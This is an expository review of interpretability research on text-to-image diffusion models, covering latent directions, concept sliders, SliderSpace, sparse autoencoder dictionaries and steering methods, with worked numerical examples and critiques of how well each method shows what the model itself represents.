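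Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also ran a user study with 80 people. For familiar facial attributes, the participants preferred the edits by 95 to 5 per cent over those of a method that retrains the whole model. However, they judged the quality of the edits, not whether equal shifts caused equal changes.

The same procedure turned faces into Neanderthals and Pixar characters, neither of which was in the face model's training data. A shift can therefore produce an attribute that does not appear in the model's ordinary pictures.

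Haas and colleagues searched for directions without using CLIP. They generated many faces with a model trained on celebrity photographs and applied PCA to the middle-layer activations. Shifting the activations along several of the leading directions changed the face's pose, sex, age or smile. Random shifts of the same size made only minor changes, and larger random shifts degraded the image. These directions are better evidence about the model itself than directions found with CLIP, because they come from differences between the model's own samples.

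These activations determine only part of the picture, as the skip connections would suggest. When Haas and colleagues swapped the middle-layer activations of two samples, features such as gender switched between the images, but each image kept its background. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) uses this property to put the content of one image into another. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues average images in the model's semantic space.

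Other researchers had less success with PCA. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) applied a similar method to h-space and found directions that severely distorted the pictures or changed several attributes at once. Both sides show selected pictures, so it is hard to tell whether the models differ or only the chosen examples do.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

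*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* reports that, in Stable Diffusion, each prompt had its own set of directions. A direction in the set had the same effect, such as zooming out, on different samples generated from that prompt, but not on samples from other prompts.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) searched for the directions in which a small change to a noisy latent most alters the model's middle layer. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions in Stable Diffusion produced lion-like features. Similar prompts gave similar directions, though the prompt's influence on them weakened later in generation. Directions from different samples were most similar at the first step and diverged afterwards. A search for directions of variation within "president" should therefore use that prompt and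 concentrate on the early steps.

Some of their directions did not meet the definition above. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park, Kwon and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. Others caused abrupt rather than gradual changes in Stable Diffusion.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures by different artists formed separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model, even when the pictures were very noisy. The clusters show that the activations carry information about style, but shifting activations in a straight line from one cluster to another might still produce a poor picture.

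### Sliders made of weights

Diffusion transformers have no narrow middle layer, but a direction can also be a small change to a model's weights, which works in either kind of denoiser. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train such changes as low-rank adapters. An adapter changes a layer's weight matrix from $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Their shared dimension is the adapter's rank. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million numbers, while a rank-one adapter has only 2,000. Training adjusts $B$ and $A$ and leaves $W_0$ unchanged. Afterwards, the user can raise or lower $\alpha$ without retraining.

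The user defines the attribute either with opposite prompts or with pairs of before-and-after pictures, which help when it is hard to describe in words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. With prompts, a slider for age might use "person" as the plain prompt $c$, "old person" as $c_+$ and "young person" as $c_-$. Training adjusts the adapter until the model's prediction for the plain prompt approaches

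$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)\big]$$

If the three predictions are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25 and $\eta$ is 2, the target is 0.50. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance, but it shifts the prediction from "young" toward "old" instead of from an empty caption toward the prompt.

A single pair of prompts can also capture an unwanted difference. For example, the old people a model generates may differ in race from the young people. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues therefore repeat the pair for several races, naming the same race in both prompts, and add up the differences. This reinforces the difference that all the pairs share, which is age.

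In SDXL, the age slider from *Concept Sliders* raised the CLIP score for the intended change by 3.93, against 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that works through cross-attention. The edited pictures were also closer to the originals, with a visual difference (LPIPS) of 0.06 against 0.15. Part of this closeness comes from keeping the slider off during the first steps, when the layout forms. *Concept Sliders* also tests a slider trained on "person" with prompts such as "doctor" and "barista", and reports that users can combine more than 50 sliders without reducing quality. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers similar control without training adapters.

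### How SliderSpace finds its own axes

Concept Sliders can cover only the attributes that somebody has thought of. SliderSpace, a later method by Gandikota and colleagues, starts with nothing but a prompt:

1. The model generates about 5,000 pictures from the prompt with different seeds. The program also keeps the predicted final image at each step.
2. CLIP turns every predicted image $\hat x$ into an embedding $\phi(\hat x)$.
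3. PCA finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which these embeddings vary most.
4. For each direction, training produces one low-rank adapter in the cross-attention layers.

The loss for adapter $i$ compares the change that the adapter causes with the direction assigned to it:

$$L_i = 1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i,\,v_i), \qquad \Delta\phi_i = \phi(\hat x^{(i)}) - \phi(\hat x)$$

Here $\hat x^{(i)}$ is the predicted image with the adapter attached. Because training averages over many seeds and steps, the adapter has to cause roughly the same kind of change each time.

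A small example shows how PCA turns variety into axes. Suppose that the embedding of a president had only two numbers, one for age (2 for old, −2 for young) and one for dress (1 for formal, −1 for casual). If all four combinations are equally common, the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component, (1, 0), corresponds to age and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. The second, (0, 1), corresponds to dress. If the adapter for age moves an embedding by (0.3, 0.1), the cosine between that change and the first component is 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. A change of (0.03, 0.01) would have the same loss, since the loss depends only on direction.

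Now suppose that the model dresses nine in ten old presidents formally and nine in ten young ones casually. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component is now about (0.92, 0.40) and accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. Its adapter would make presidents both older and more formal. The adapter for the second component, (−0.40, 0.92), would make them more formal but younger. PCA always produces perpendicular axes, but an axis may not correspond to an attribute people have a name for.

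### What the sliders do in distilled SDXL

SliderSpace finds 64 directions in under two hours on one GPU for SDXL-DMD, the distilled model used in most of the experiments. Gandikota and colleagues show sliders for concepts such as "monster", "car", "scientist" and "cowboy", but not "president". They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare pairs of pictures and name the sliders, and they warn that its labels are not always accurate.

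To measure variety, they generated 2,500 pictures for each concept, switching on three of 32 sliders at random for each picture. The pictures differed more than those from the distilled model alone, according to DreamSim, a network that measures visual similarity, while their CLIP match to the prompt stayed about the same. People who compared grids of pictures also tended to choose SliderSpace:

| SliderSpace compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
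|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

Switching on random changes would probably increase variety, whatever the changes were. A set of adapters trained on random directions in CLIP's space would be a useful control to show how much the principal components contribute.

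In the tests on concepts and art styles, the axes came from pictures made by undistilled SDXL, and the adapters then applied them to the distilled model. This probably works because the two models process images similarly, given that adapters transfer between them. In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues used the distilled model's own pictures, with 8,000 prompts that a language model had expanded. The resulting 64 general sliders improved the distilled model's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72.

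The art test has the best point of comparison, a list of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate, which the community project ParrotZone compiled by manual search. Gandikota and colleagues found 64 SliderSpace directions for the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and generated equal numbers of pictures with random sliders and with the artists' names. The slider pictures were closer by FID to the named-artist pictures than pictures made with a generic prompt, style names from language models, or 64 Concept Sliders. Ten SliderSpace directions did as well as the 64 Concept Sliders. When people compared SliderSpace pictures directly with named-artist pictures, they chose SliderSpace 54 per cent of the time for diversity and 63 per cent for usefulness.

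The catalogue records what SDXL can draw from a prompt without any adapter, so this result suggests that the sliders mostly expose styles the model had already learned. But FID compares whole sets of pictures, and Gandikota and colleagues accept that individual directions may not match individual artists.

Some directions are not specific to a concept. Sliders for "person", found using the face-recognition network FaceNet in place of CLIP, controlled age and appearance. These sliders also worked for "police", "athlete" and even "dog". An age slider found with the prompt "a president" might likewise be a general control for age.

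### Whether the model already used the axis

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that diffusion models may develop structured internal representations of visual concepts without supervision. The main objection is that their method, SliderSpace, finds its axes in CLIP's space and then trains new weights to produce them. A working slider shows that the model can be trained to vary its images along an axis, but the model may not have used that axis before the new weights were added.

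Their own experiments support the first half of this objection. When they applied the method directly to the predicted images, without CLIP, the sliders controlled colour, texture and shape instead of more meaningful attributes. The axes therefore depend on both the generator and how the researchers measure differences between images. Kwon and colleagues' Neanderthal result supports the second half, because a fitted change produced something absent from the model's training data.

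Still, the adapters are too small to contain much of the picture. A rank-one adapter consists of a column $b$ and a row $a$, and what it adds to a layer's output is

$$\alpha\,BA\,h = \alpha\,(a \cdot h)\,b$$

Each adapter calculates one number from its layer's input and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Even with one in every cross-attention layer, the adapters can store little information about how to draw wrinkles, grey hair and thinner skin on a face in any position, so most of that ability must come from the original weights. A slider that ages presidents consistently is therefore good evidence that the model can draw age as an attribute and that a simple internal signal can control it. It is uncertain whether the model produces that signal itself when the seed determines a president's age.

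A test without the adapter could settle much of this. Let $\hat b$ be the vector $b$ scaled to length 1, and let $o$ be the output of the layer that the adapter changed. A researcher could generate several hundred presidents from the ordinary prompt and record $o \cdot \hat b$ for each. If the model uses the axis, this number should predict the president's age in new pictures. The researcher would then replace it with its average, $m$, and generate the same seeds again:

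$$o' = o + (m - o \cdot \hat b)\,\hat b$$

If the number is 5 for a typical old president and 1 for a typical young one, with an average of 3, every president now gets 3. If the ages then converge while dress and background vary as much as before, and fixing random directions with the same variance has no such effect, that would show that the model relied on this axis to vary age. If the ages kept varying, the adapter might have created a new way to vary them, or the model might carry information about age along several routes.

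The PCA by Haas and colleagues is a partial test of this kind in a face model, because its directions come from ordinary activations and it adds no weights. SliderSpace works on large text-to-image models, including the transformer FLUX Schnell, but Gandikota and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Attributes that one model adds and another does not

Two models can attach different attributes to the same kind of prompt. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, introduce a method called CompCon that searches for these differences. Both models receive the same prompts, and a vision-language model looks at their pictures side by side and lists attributes that appear more often in one model's row. CLIP then checks each attribute. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the attribute's similarity to the two models' pictures for one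 prompt, the prompt counts as divergent if

$$s_1 > t \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 - s_2 > \delta$$

For example, with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.05, similarities of 0.27 and 0.18 would count as divergent, but 0.27 and 0.25 would not. A language model then describes what the divergent prompts have in common, writes new prompts that fit the description, and revises the description based on how many of the new prompts also diverge.

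Compared with SDXL-Lightning, PixArt added flames to images for prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to images for prompts about sadness and solitude. It also drew older men for traditional professions. If PixArt's presidents are old men and another model's are more mixed, old age is an association PixArt learned rather than a necessary part of picturing a president.

CompCon examines only finished pictures, so the "representations" in the paper's title are patterns in those pictures. Researchers can use its results to choose which attributes to look for inside each model, but finding the cause of a difference between models requires separate investigation. For instance, SDXL-Lightning is a distilled model, and an attribute could be missing from its pictures because distillation reduced their variety.

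## Sparse features in the denoiser

SliderSpace finds its axes in CLIP's vector space, whereas a sparse autoencoder works directly on the denoiser's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. If the denoiser used elements that stood for "suit", "grey hair" and "flag" whenever it drew a president, those elements would be strong candidates for the concept's separable features.

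### From neurons to dictionary elements

Neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes, are the simplest units to study, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each thing has its own direction instead of its own number. This lets a layer whose activation has 1,280 numbers represent far more than 1,280 things. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network can tolerate this interference if it uses only a few directions at once.

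Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the model used three directions: (1, 0) for a suit, (0, 1) for a flag and (0.6, 0.8) for a medal. A medal of strength 2 would give the activation (1.2, 1.6). Anyone who read the two numbers separately would conclude that this part of the picture contained a suit and a flag.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. Its encoder calculates a coefficient for each dictionary element, and its decoder adds up the elements in those proportions:

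$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b')\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $s$ is the list of coefficients, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to 0. ReLU replaces negative coefficients with 0. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary elements, and $b$ and $b'$ are learned offsets.

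In the example, suppose the rows of the encoder equal the three directions, the offsets are 0 and $k = 1$. The coefficients for (1.2, 1.6) are 1.2 for the suit, 1.6 for the flag and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 for the medal. Only the medal is kept, because its coefficient is the largest, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which is the original activation. For the activation (3, 1), the coefficients are 3, 1 and 2.6, so only the suit is kept. The decoder returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

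Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce this error. Surkov and colleagues use the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert h - \hat h_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2$$

The second term applies to "dead" elements, which have had a coefficient of 0 for the last 10 million training examples. It reconstructs the activation from up to 256 of them, so training pushes them toward being useful again.

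Researchers usually call the elements features, although nothing in this loss refers to meaning.

### Elements for clothes, parties and fur

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They chose the four with the largest effect on the image and trained a dictionary of 5,120 elements for each. They trained each dictionary on the vectors that its block adds to the activations passing through it. They collected these vectors at 16 by 16 positions for each of 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million vectors per block.

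To test whether an element corresponds to one kind of thing, they took ten pictures in which it was highly active and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were. In down.2.1, a block late in the downsampling half of the U-Net, the average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons, 0.66 for the first 50 PCA components and 0.57 for random pictures. These figures are consistent with Chefer and colleagues' earlier finding that PCA components of the activations are hard to interpret.

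GPT-4o wrote captions for the elements in down.2.1, such as "Upper body clothing and attire" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The researchers then gave the image model an empty prompt and switched on one element at a time, with all the others in the block switched off. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP match of 0.19 with the element's caption, compared with 0.21 for pictures that strongly activated the element in ordinary use and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o had not seen the pictures from the empty prompt, so this is good evidence that the elements have the effects their captions describe.

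The elements were less reliable as detectors. When Surkov and colleagues ran the prompts closest in meaning to an element's caption, the element was active somewhere in the picture only 60 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for a random baseline. They suggest that some captions were imprecise and that the model did not always follow the prompt. Even so, an inactive "suit" element would be weak evidence that a picture contains no suit.

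Surkov and colleagues' most detailed example uses a prompt for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, one element affected the type of suit, another the shirt, and others the strings of lights or the people in the background. Elements in a later block corresponded to suit buttons and collars, and elements in the block after that to fur, light and shadow. Reducing the element they relate to the phrase "professor sloth" removed the sloth's cartoon-like face, so the example does not show that the model has an element for "professor".

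Across many pictures, down.2.1 mostly controlled composition, up.0.0 local details, and up.0.1 colour, texture and style. Interventions in the middle block, mid.0, had only subtle effects. This is surprising because Kwon and colleagues had success with the narrowest part of a face model, though the two studies changed different quantities in different models.

Surkov and colleagues also moved elements between pictures. They generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise, found the elements most typical of each animal, and added pig elements to the bunny while removing bunny ones. Across nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs of prompts, editing sparse elements matched the desired description better than editing neurons did for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

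### Changes across the denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues found that a dictionary learned from one-step generation also worked in SDXL Turbo with four steps and in ordinary SDXL with 25, even though the activations change as the noise disappears. The same dictionary elements stayed active through most of the process.

In ordinary SDXL, guidance makes the intervention's effect depend on whether researchers change the calculation for the prompt, the empty caption, or both. Suppose an element shifts a noise prediction by δ and the guidance scale is 7. If researchers add the element to both calculations, the final shift is 7δ − 6δ = δ. Adding it only for the prompt gives 7δ, and also subtracting it for the empty caption gives 13δ. The real network is not this linear, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same order. A tiger texture did not appear with the first method but did with the second,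 and the third worked best.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* trains separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each dictionary has 5,120 elements and is trained on data from 50-step generations using 200,000 prompts. The study labels each element according to which objects in the finished pictures appear where that element is active.

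The effects of the interventions depended on when they were applied. To control composition, the study strengthened an object's elements in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, then used a separate segmentation model to check whether the object appeared in that quarter. To control style, it added an element for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position, and counted any increase in the picture's CLIP similarity to the target as a success.

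| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style closer to target | Visual change from style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25 per cent for the position test. The style test is lenient, since an edit that moved the similarity up or down at random would succeed half the time. The difference between early, middle and late style edits is clearer in the example pictures. Early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, middle ones changed the style and preserved the layout, and late ones changed only minor textures.

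The position test varied the strength of the edits as well as their timing. The strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so stronger edits could explain part of the early success. However, even at 400, the middle-stage edits distorted the pictures without moving the main objects. In one case, a teacup turned into a book while the large book stayed where it was.

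Separate dictionaries can fit each stage more closely, but element 1,722 in one has no fixed relation to element 1,722 in another, so a president's "age" element would be hard to follow from start to finish. The study had to match elements through the words in their labels. TIDE (Huang and colleagues), cited in *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses time-aware sparse autoencoders in diffusion transformers. Surkov and colleagues point to crosscoders, which learn one set of elements for several layers, as another possible way to connect a model's parts and steps.

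### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) describes training sparse autoencoders on activations from FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Most of the variance in these activations lay along a few dozen directions, which made training difficult. If one direction has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, an autoencoder can explain 99 per cent of the total while ignoring the second. In the first attempts, more than 99 per cent of the autoencoder's elements were dead. Rescaling the directions to have equal variance reduced this to below 30 per cent.

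They examined a dictionary of 64,000 elements at layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, the distilled version. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described what activated each element, then tried to use the description to recognise matching pictures. The sparse elements generally scored better than neurons, although a few neurons scored very well.

Steering worked only when the prompt was related to the element. For example, an element for anime style affected "A cartoon" but not "A person". Directions in Stable Diffusion also depended on the prompt, so an element that changes the dress of "a president" might do nothing for "a bus driver". Subtracting elements could remove only small details.

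Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how its input was treated. One dictionary explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using 1.5 per cent of its elements. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct its input extremely well and still leave very few elements in which to look for a concept.

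### Starting from a named concept

The captions and labels described so far describe what each element represents. To study "president", a researcher has to find which elements, if any, the model uses for that concept. A thousand well-labelled elements may not include one called "president". The concept could depend on a combination of elements for faces, suits and flags, or on something the dictionary failed to capture.

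Xu and colleagues use text to search for elements. For each element, they take the 64 image patches from different pictures that activate it most and average their SigLIP 2 embeddings. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 places images and texts in one space, so they can embed a text query and pick the element with the closest average. The query "red dress" may just return an element for dresses, so they also try subtracting the embedding of "dress" first.

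Suppose the embeddings had one number for "dress" and one for "red", with "red dress" at (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" at (1, 0). The query "red dress" scores 0.8 against a dress element at (1, 0) and 0.6 against a red element at (0, 1), so it selects the dress element. Subtracting "dress" from the query gives (−0.2, 0.6), which is closer to the red element. One could subtract "a man in a suit" from "president" in the same way.

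In 1,000 tests on colours, materials, patterns and similar attributes, subtraction improved the average match to the target for every dictionary used for steering. The best single elements achieved 86 per cent of the gain from a "dense" reference in SANA-Sprint and 78 per cent in Nitro-1-PixArt. The dense reference adds the whole difference between the activations for the original and desired pictures. The dictionaries from SANA-Sprint also worked in its slower teacher model, where the best figure was again 86 per cent.

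These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because SigLIP 2 both selects the element and scores the result, and Xu and colleagues report the edit strength that scored best in each test. The edits also weren't especially local. In SANA-Sprint, all the elements selected by subtraction changed the surroundings more on average than the dense reference did.

CASL, a method that He and colleagues published in 2026, learns a connection between a named concept and the dictionary. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes it as a linear map from the element coefficients to a change in the block's output:

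$$\Delta h = W_\Delta s + b_\Delta$$

Training adjusts the map until the picture's CLIP embedding changes in the same direction as the text embedding does when "a photo" becomes, for example, "a photo of a dog". CASL then takes the element with the largest column in $W_\Delta$ as the element for that concept. To edit a picture, CASL adds this learned column instead of the original dictionary element, so the main objection to SliderSpace applies to CASL too.

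### How ESSI selects its elements

ESSI, Baker's own method, also starts with a concept, but it needs no training through the denoiser. It uses SDXL Turbo and the dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues:

1. The model makes 25 pictures of each concept from different prompts, and the program records the element coefficients at every position.
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the region that contains the object.
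3. The program ranks the elements by how much larger a share of the total activity they have in this object's regions than in those of other objects.
4. It finds the smallest group of top-ranked elements that can separate positions inside the object from positions outside it.

With $\mu_i(c)$ as the average coefficient of element $i$ inside the regions for concept $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ as the average for the other concepts, the ranking score is

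$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

In the last step, the program fits a linear classifier to a few elements and compares it with one that uses all 5,120. The smaller classifier must reach 95 per cent of the full one's accuracy on test pictures. If the full classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, the target is 85.5 per cent.

This target can be too easy for small objects. If a bird covers 4 per cent of the positions, a classifier that always predicts "no bird" is right at 96 per cent of them. Baker describes a correction for unequal group sizes in two competing methods, but not in ESSI's classifier.

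Baker reports that the limit was 64 elements, but not how many each concept needed. For frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, ESSI had exactly the same insertion scores as two other methods. One of those could use at most eight elements, and the other could use only 1, 2, 5, or 10 or more. The three methods probably chose the same elements, in which case five or fewer were enough for each of these concepts.

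### Removing and inserting the same concept

Baker used each selected set for two opposite tests. Removal changes the coefficients $s_i$ of the selected elements and subtracts the difference from the activation. Insertion adds the same elements inside the region of another object:

$$\text{removal: } h' = h - W_{\text{dec}}(s - \tilde s), \qquad \text{insertion: } h' = h + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,v$$

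In $\tilde s$, the selected coefficients are multiplied by 0 or a negative number. The vector $v$ contains typical coefficients for the selected elements and 0 for all others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The tests covered 20 object categories. The removal score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of how often a classifier no longer recognised the target and how often it still recognised other objects. With no edit, it is about 0.5. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the target divided by the average change for the other objects, so 1 means the edit affected the target no more than the rest.

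| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, automatic strength | Insertion, strength from removal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 | 2.641 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.481 | 2.520 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.860 | 1.882 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 | 2.476 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.510 |

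SAeUron, an earlier method designed for removal, was better at removing objects, while ESSI had the highest single insertion score. ESSI's main advantage is that selecting the elements takes about 9,000 times fewer calculations than SAeUron and 2,000 times fewer than CASL. But its best scores required a search over strengths that takes about 1,100 times as many calculations as the selection.

CASL's low scores may be weak evidence about the original method. He et al. tested it on facial attributes, using 50-step generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Baker had to choose some training settings that their paper does not specify, and found none that worked well in SDXL Turbo.

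The averages conceal large differences between concepts. With the searched strengths, ESSI's results included these:

| Concept | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0.995 | 3.838 |
| Rabbits | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| Jellyfish | 0.930 | 0.613 |
| Human | 0.510 | 2.601 |

The horse elements worked in both tests. The rabbit elements removed rabbits almost perfectly, but adding them elsewhere changed the classifier's scores for other objects slightly more than its score for rabbits. The human elements had the opposite problem. Their removal score was 0.510, which is what one would get if about one picture in 50 lost its human and everything else stayed recognisable.

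The dictionary may still contain the right elements for humans despite this failure. SAeUron, which selects from the same dictionary but averages over the whole picture instead of the marked region, scored 0.869 at removing humans. Later blocks can also restore a person after an edit, because the prompt still describes one.

The insertion score uses the size of each change regardless of sign, so an edit that made a picture look less like a horse could also score well. All the results come from a single seed per prompt, with only 19 pictures for each inserted concept.

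### What a test of "president" would require

None of these studies tests "president" or a comparable social role as a concept. The closest cases are Baker's "human" and the professor sloth. ESSI could take "president" as input, but it would currently probably return elements for something more general.

Suppose an element for human faces makes up 20 per cent of the activity in pictures of presidents and 2 per cent in pictures of dogs, towers and sandwiches. Its ranking score is the difference, 0.18. An element for a lapel pin that makes up 1 per cent of the activity in pictures of presidents and none in the other pictures scores only 0.01. If the comparison pictures showed judges, actors and bus drivers instead, the face element would score about 0, and the pin would rank above it.

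The classifier would need the same change. It now separates the person from the background of the same picture, which elements for faces and clothes can do without anything specific to presidents. A better version would separate positions inside presidents from positions inside other people. The segmentation mask would also have to include the flag and the lectern, or cover the whole picture, because some features of a president are not on the president's body.

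If removing the selected elements from "a president" left an ordinary person in an ordinary room, those elements would be necessary for drawing a president. If adding them to "a person" produced a president, they would be enough to produce one, at least for that prompt. Control pictures of judges and business executives would show whether the edit affected presidents in particular or formal dress in general.

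### Whether the elements belong to the model

Sparse autoencoders were adopted for image models from research on language models, and most of the objections to them come from the same research. One objection is that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries of features. If one represented a president with "old" and "formal" and another with "elder statesman" and "young executive", neither list could be called the model's own.

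Shabalin and colleagues built dictionaries for FLUX.1 with both sparse autoencoders and ITDA, a method whose elements are real activations taken from the data. The two methods had similar interpretability scores, but ITDA's elements mostly corresponded to colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoders' corresponded more often to objects such as hats and faces.

Different dictionaries can still be useful for the same interventions. Xu and colleagues steered SANA-Sprint with 15 dictionaries, and all of them produced the requested attributes to some extent. With subtraction, the weakest dictionary had about three quarters of the strongest one's gain. This is evidence that the activations contain directions for these attributes, but it doesn't establish that the model divides its activations into the elements of any particular dictionary. A fairer test of stability would train the same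 autoencoder several times and compare the elements for one concept, as Chefer and colleagues did with Conceptor's words.

An autoencoder limited to $k$ elements at each position uses fewer of them by learning one element for "tuxedo" instead of combining "suit", "black" and "bow tie". A larger dictionary has room for more of these specialised elements, so "suit" may split into several. The general "suit" element may then stop activating on tuxedos because the specialised one already covers them, which researchers call absorption.

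Something similar may happen in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* reports that several elements were often active on the same object, such as the food in a bowl. In one picture of a church, the region predicted for "church" included the doors and windows in the middle of generation but not at the end, perhaps because more specific elements were active there instead. The number of elements that make up "president" could therefore depend on the dictionary size and $k$. Selecting a group of elements, as ESSI does, helps with splitting only if the ranking includes all the relevant elements.

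A third objection is that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce elements that look interpretable. Pictures are full of regularities, and even a random network will respond differently to blue sky and red cloth. Shabalin and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues on this problem and warn that their own automatic labels may pick up simple traits such as colour. Some elements in Stable Diffusion 1.4 were active only at a corner or edge, whatever the picture showed, and may exist only to reduce the reconstruction error.

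Chen and colleagues also ran their probe analysis on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, and the missing control for sparse autoencoders could follow the same design. Interventions answer the objection better, because a denoiser with random weights cannot draw a suit, so no element in it could change one suit into another. The objection still applies to labels based only on the pictures that activate an element.

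### Comparisons with simpler edits

Simple methods sometimes work as well as a dictionary or better. Surkov and colleagues added the entire activation difference between two pictures, without dividing it into elements, and called this "highly effective". As they transferred more sparse elements, the result approached that of the simple method. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the entire difference beat the average result of each single-element method in all three models.

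Rewriting the prompt is even simpler. In SANA-Sprint, it improved the match to the requested attribute by 0.038, compared with 0.033 for the best dictionary, but it changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much. Prompt rewriting and the dense difference both require a description of the desired picture, and the dense difference requires generating that picture first. Once the dictionary exists, selecting an element requires only a short query.

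Those practical differences may determine which method is better for editing, but a dense difference has a more basic limitation for understanding "president". It might turn a person into a president without showing whether the suit, the age and the flag are separate. A dictionary offers candidates for the parts, and researchers can change them one at a time. But Baker suggests that neurons may respond to fewer unrelated things than people assume, in which case sparse autoencoders might not be necessary. The few very interpretable neurons in FLUX.1 are a reason to include neurons in any test of "president", alongside the dictionary and the dense difference.

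## Where the concept is held and what editing shows

Researchers have to choose a layer of the model before they can train a dictionary of features. For "president", that choice raises the broader question of which part of the model supplies the information about what a president looks like. It could be the word embedding, the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoiser.

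The word embedding is the least likely of the candidate locations for the concept. Without it, the model could not identify the word in the prompt, but the embedding is the same in "a bank president" and "the president of France", so later parts of the model must turn it into particular faces, suits and flags.

### Pictures from unfinished text vectors

A text encoder processes the prompt in a series of layers, and the denoiser normally receives only the finished vectors. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, give the denoiser the output of an earlier layer instead and look at the picture it produces:

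$$I_l = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(\mathbf{h}^l)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the set of vectors after layer $l$, one for each position in the prompt, and Diff is the whole process of generating an image from them. The function $\text{ln}_f$ is the encoder's final normalisation step, which puts the vectors into the form that cross-attention takes as input. The method involves no training, so it cannot add information about the concept.

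Toker and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP text encoder, and to DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They generated pictures from every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt. Ten people and GPT-4V then answered about 66,560 questions, such as whether a particular animal appeared.

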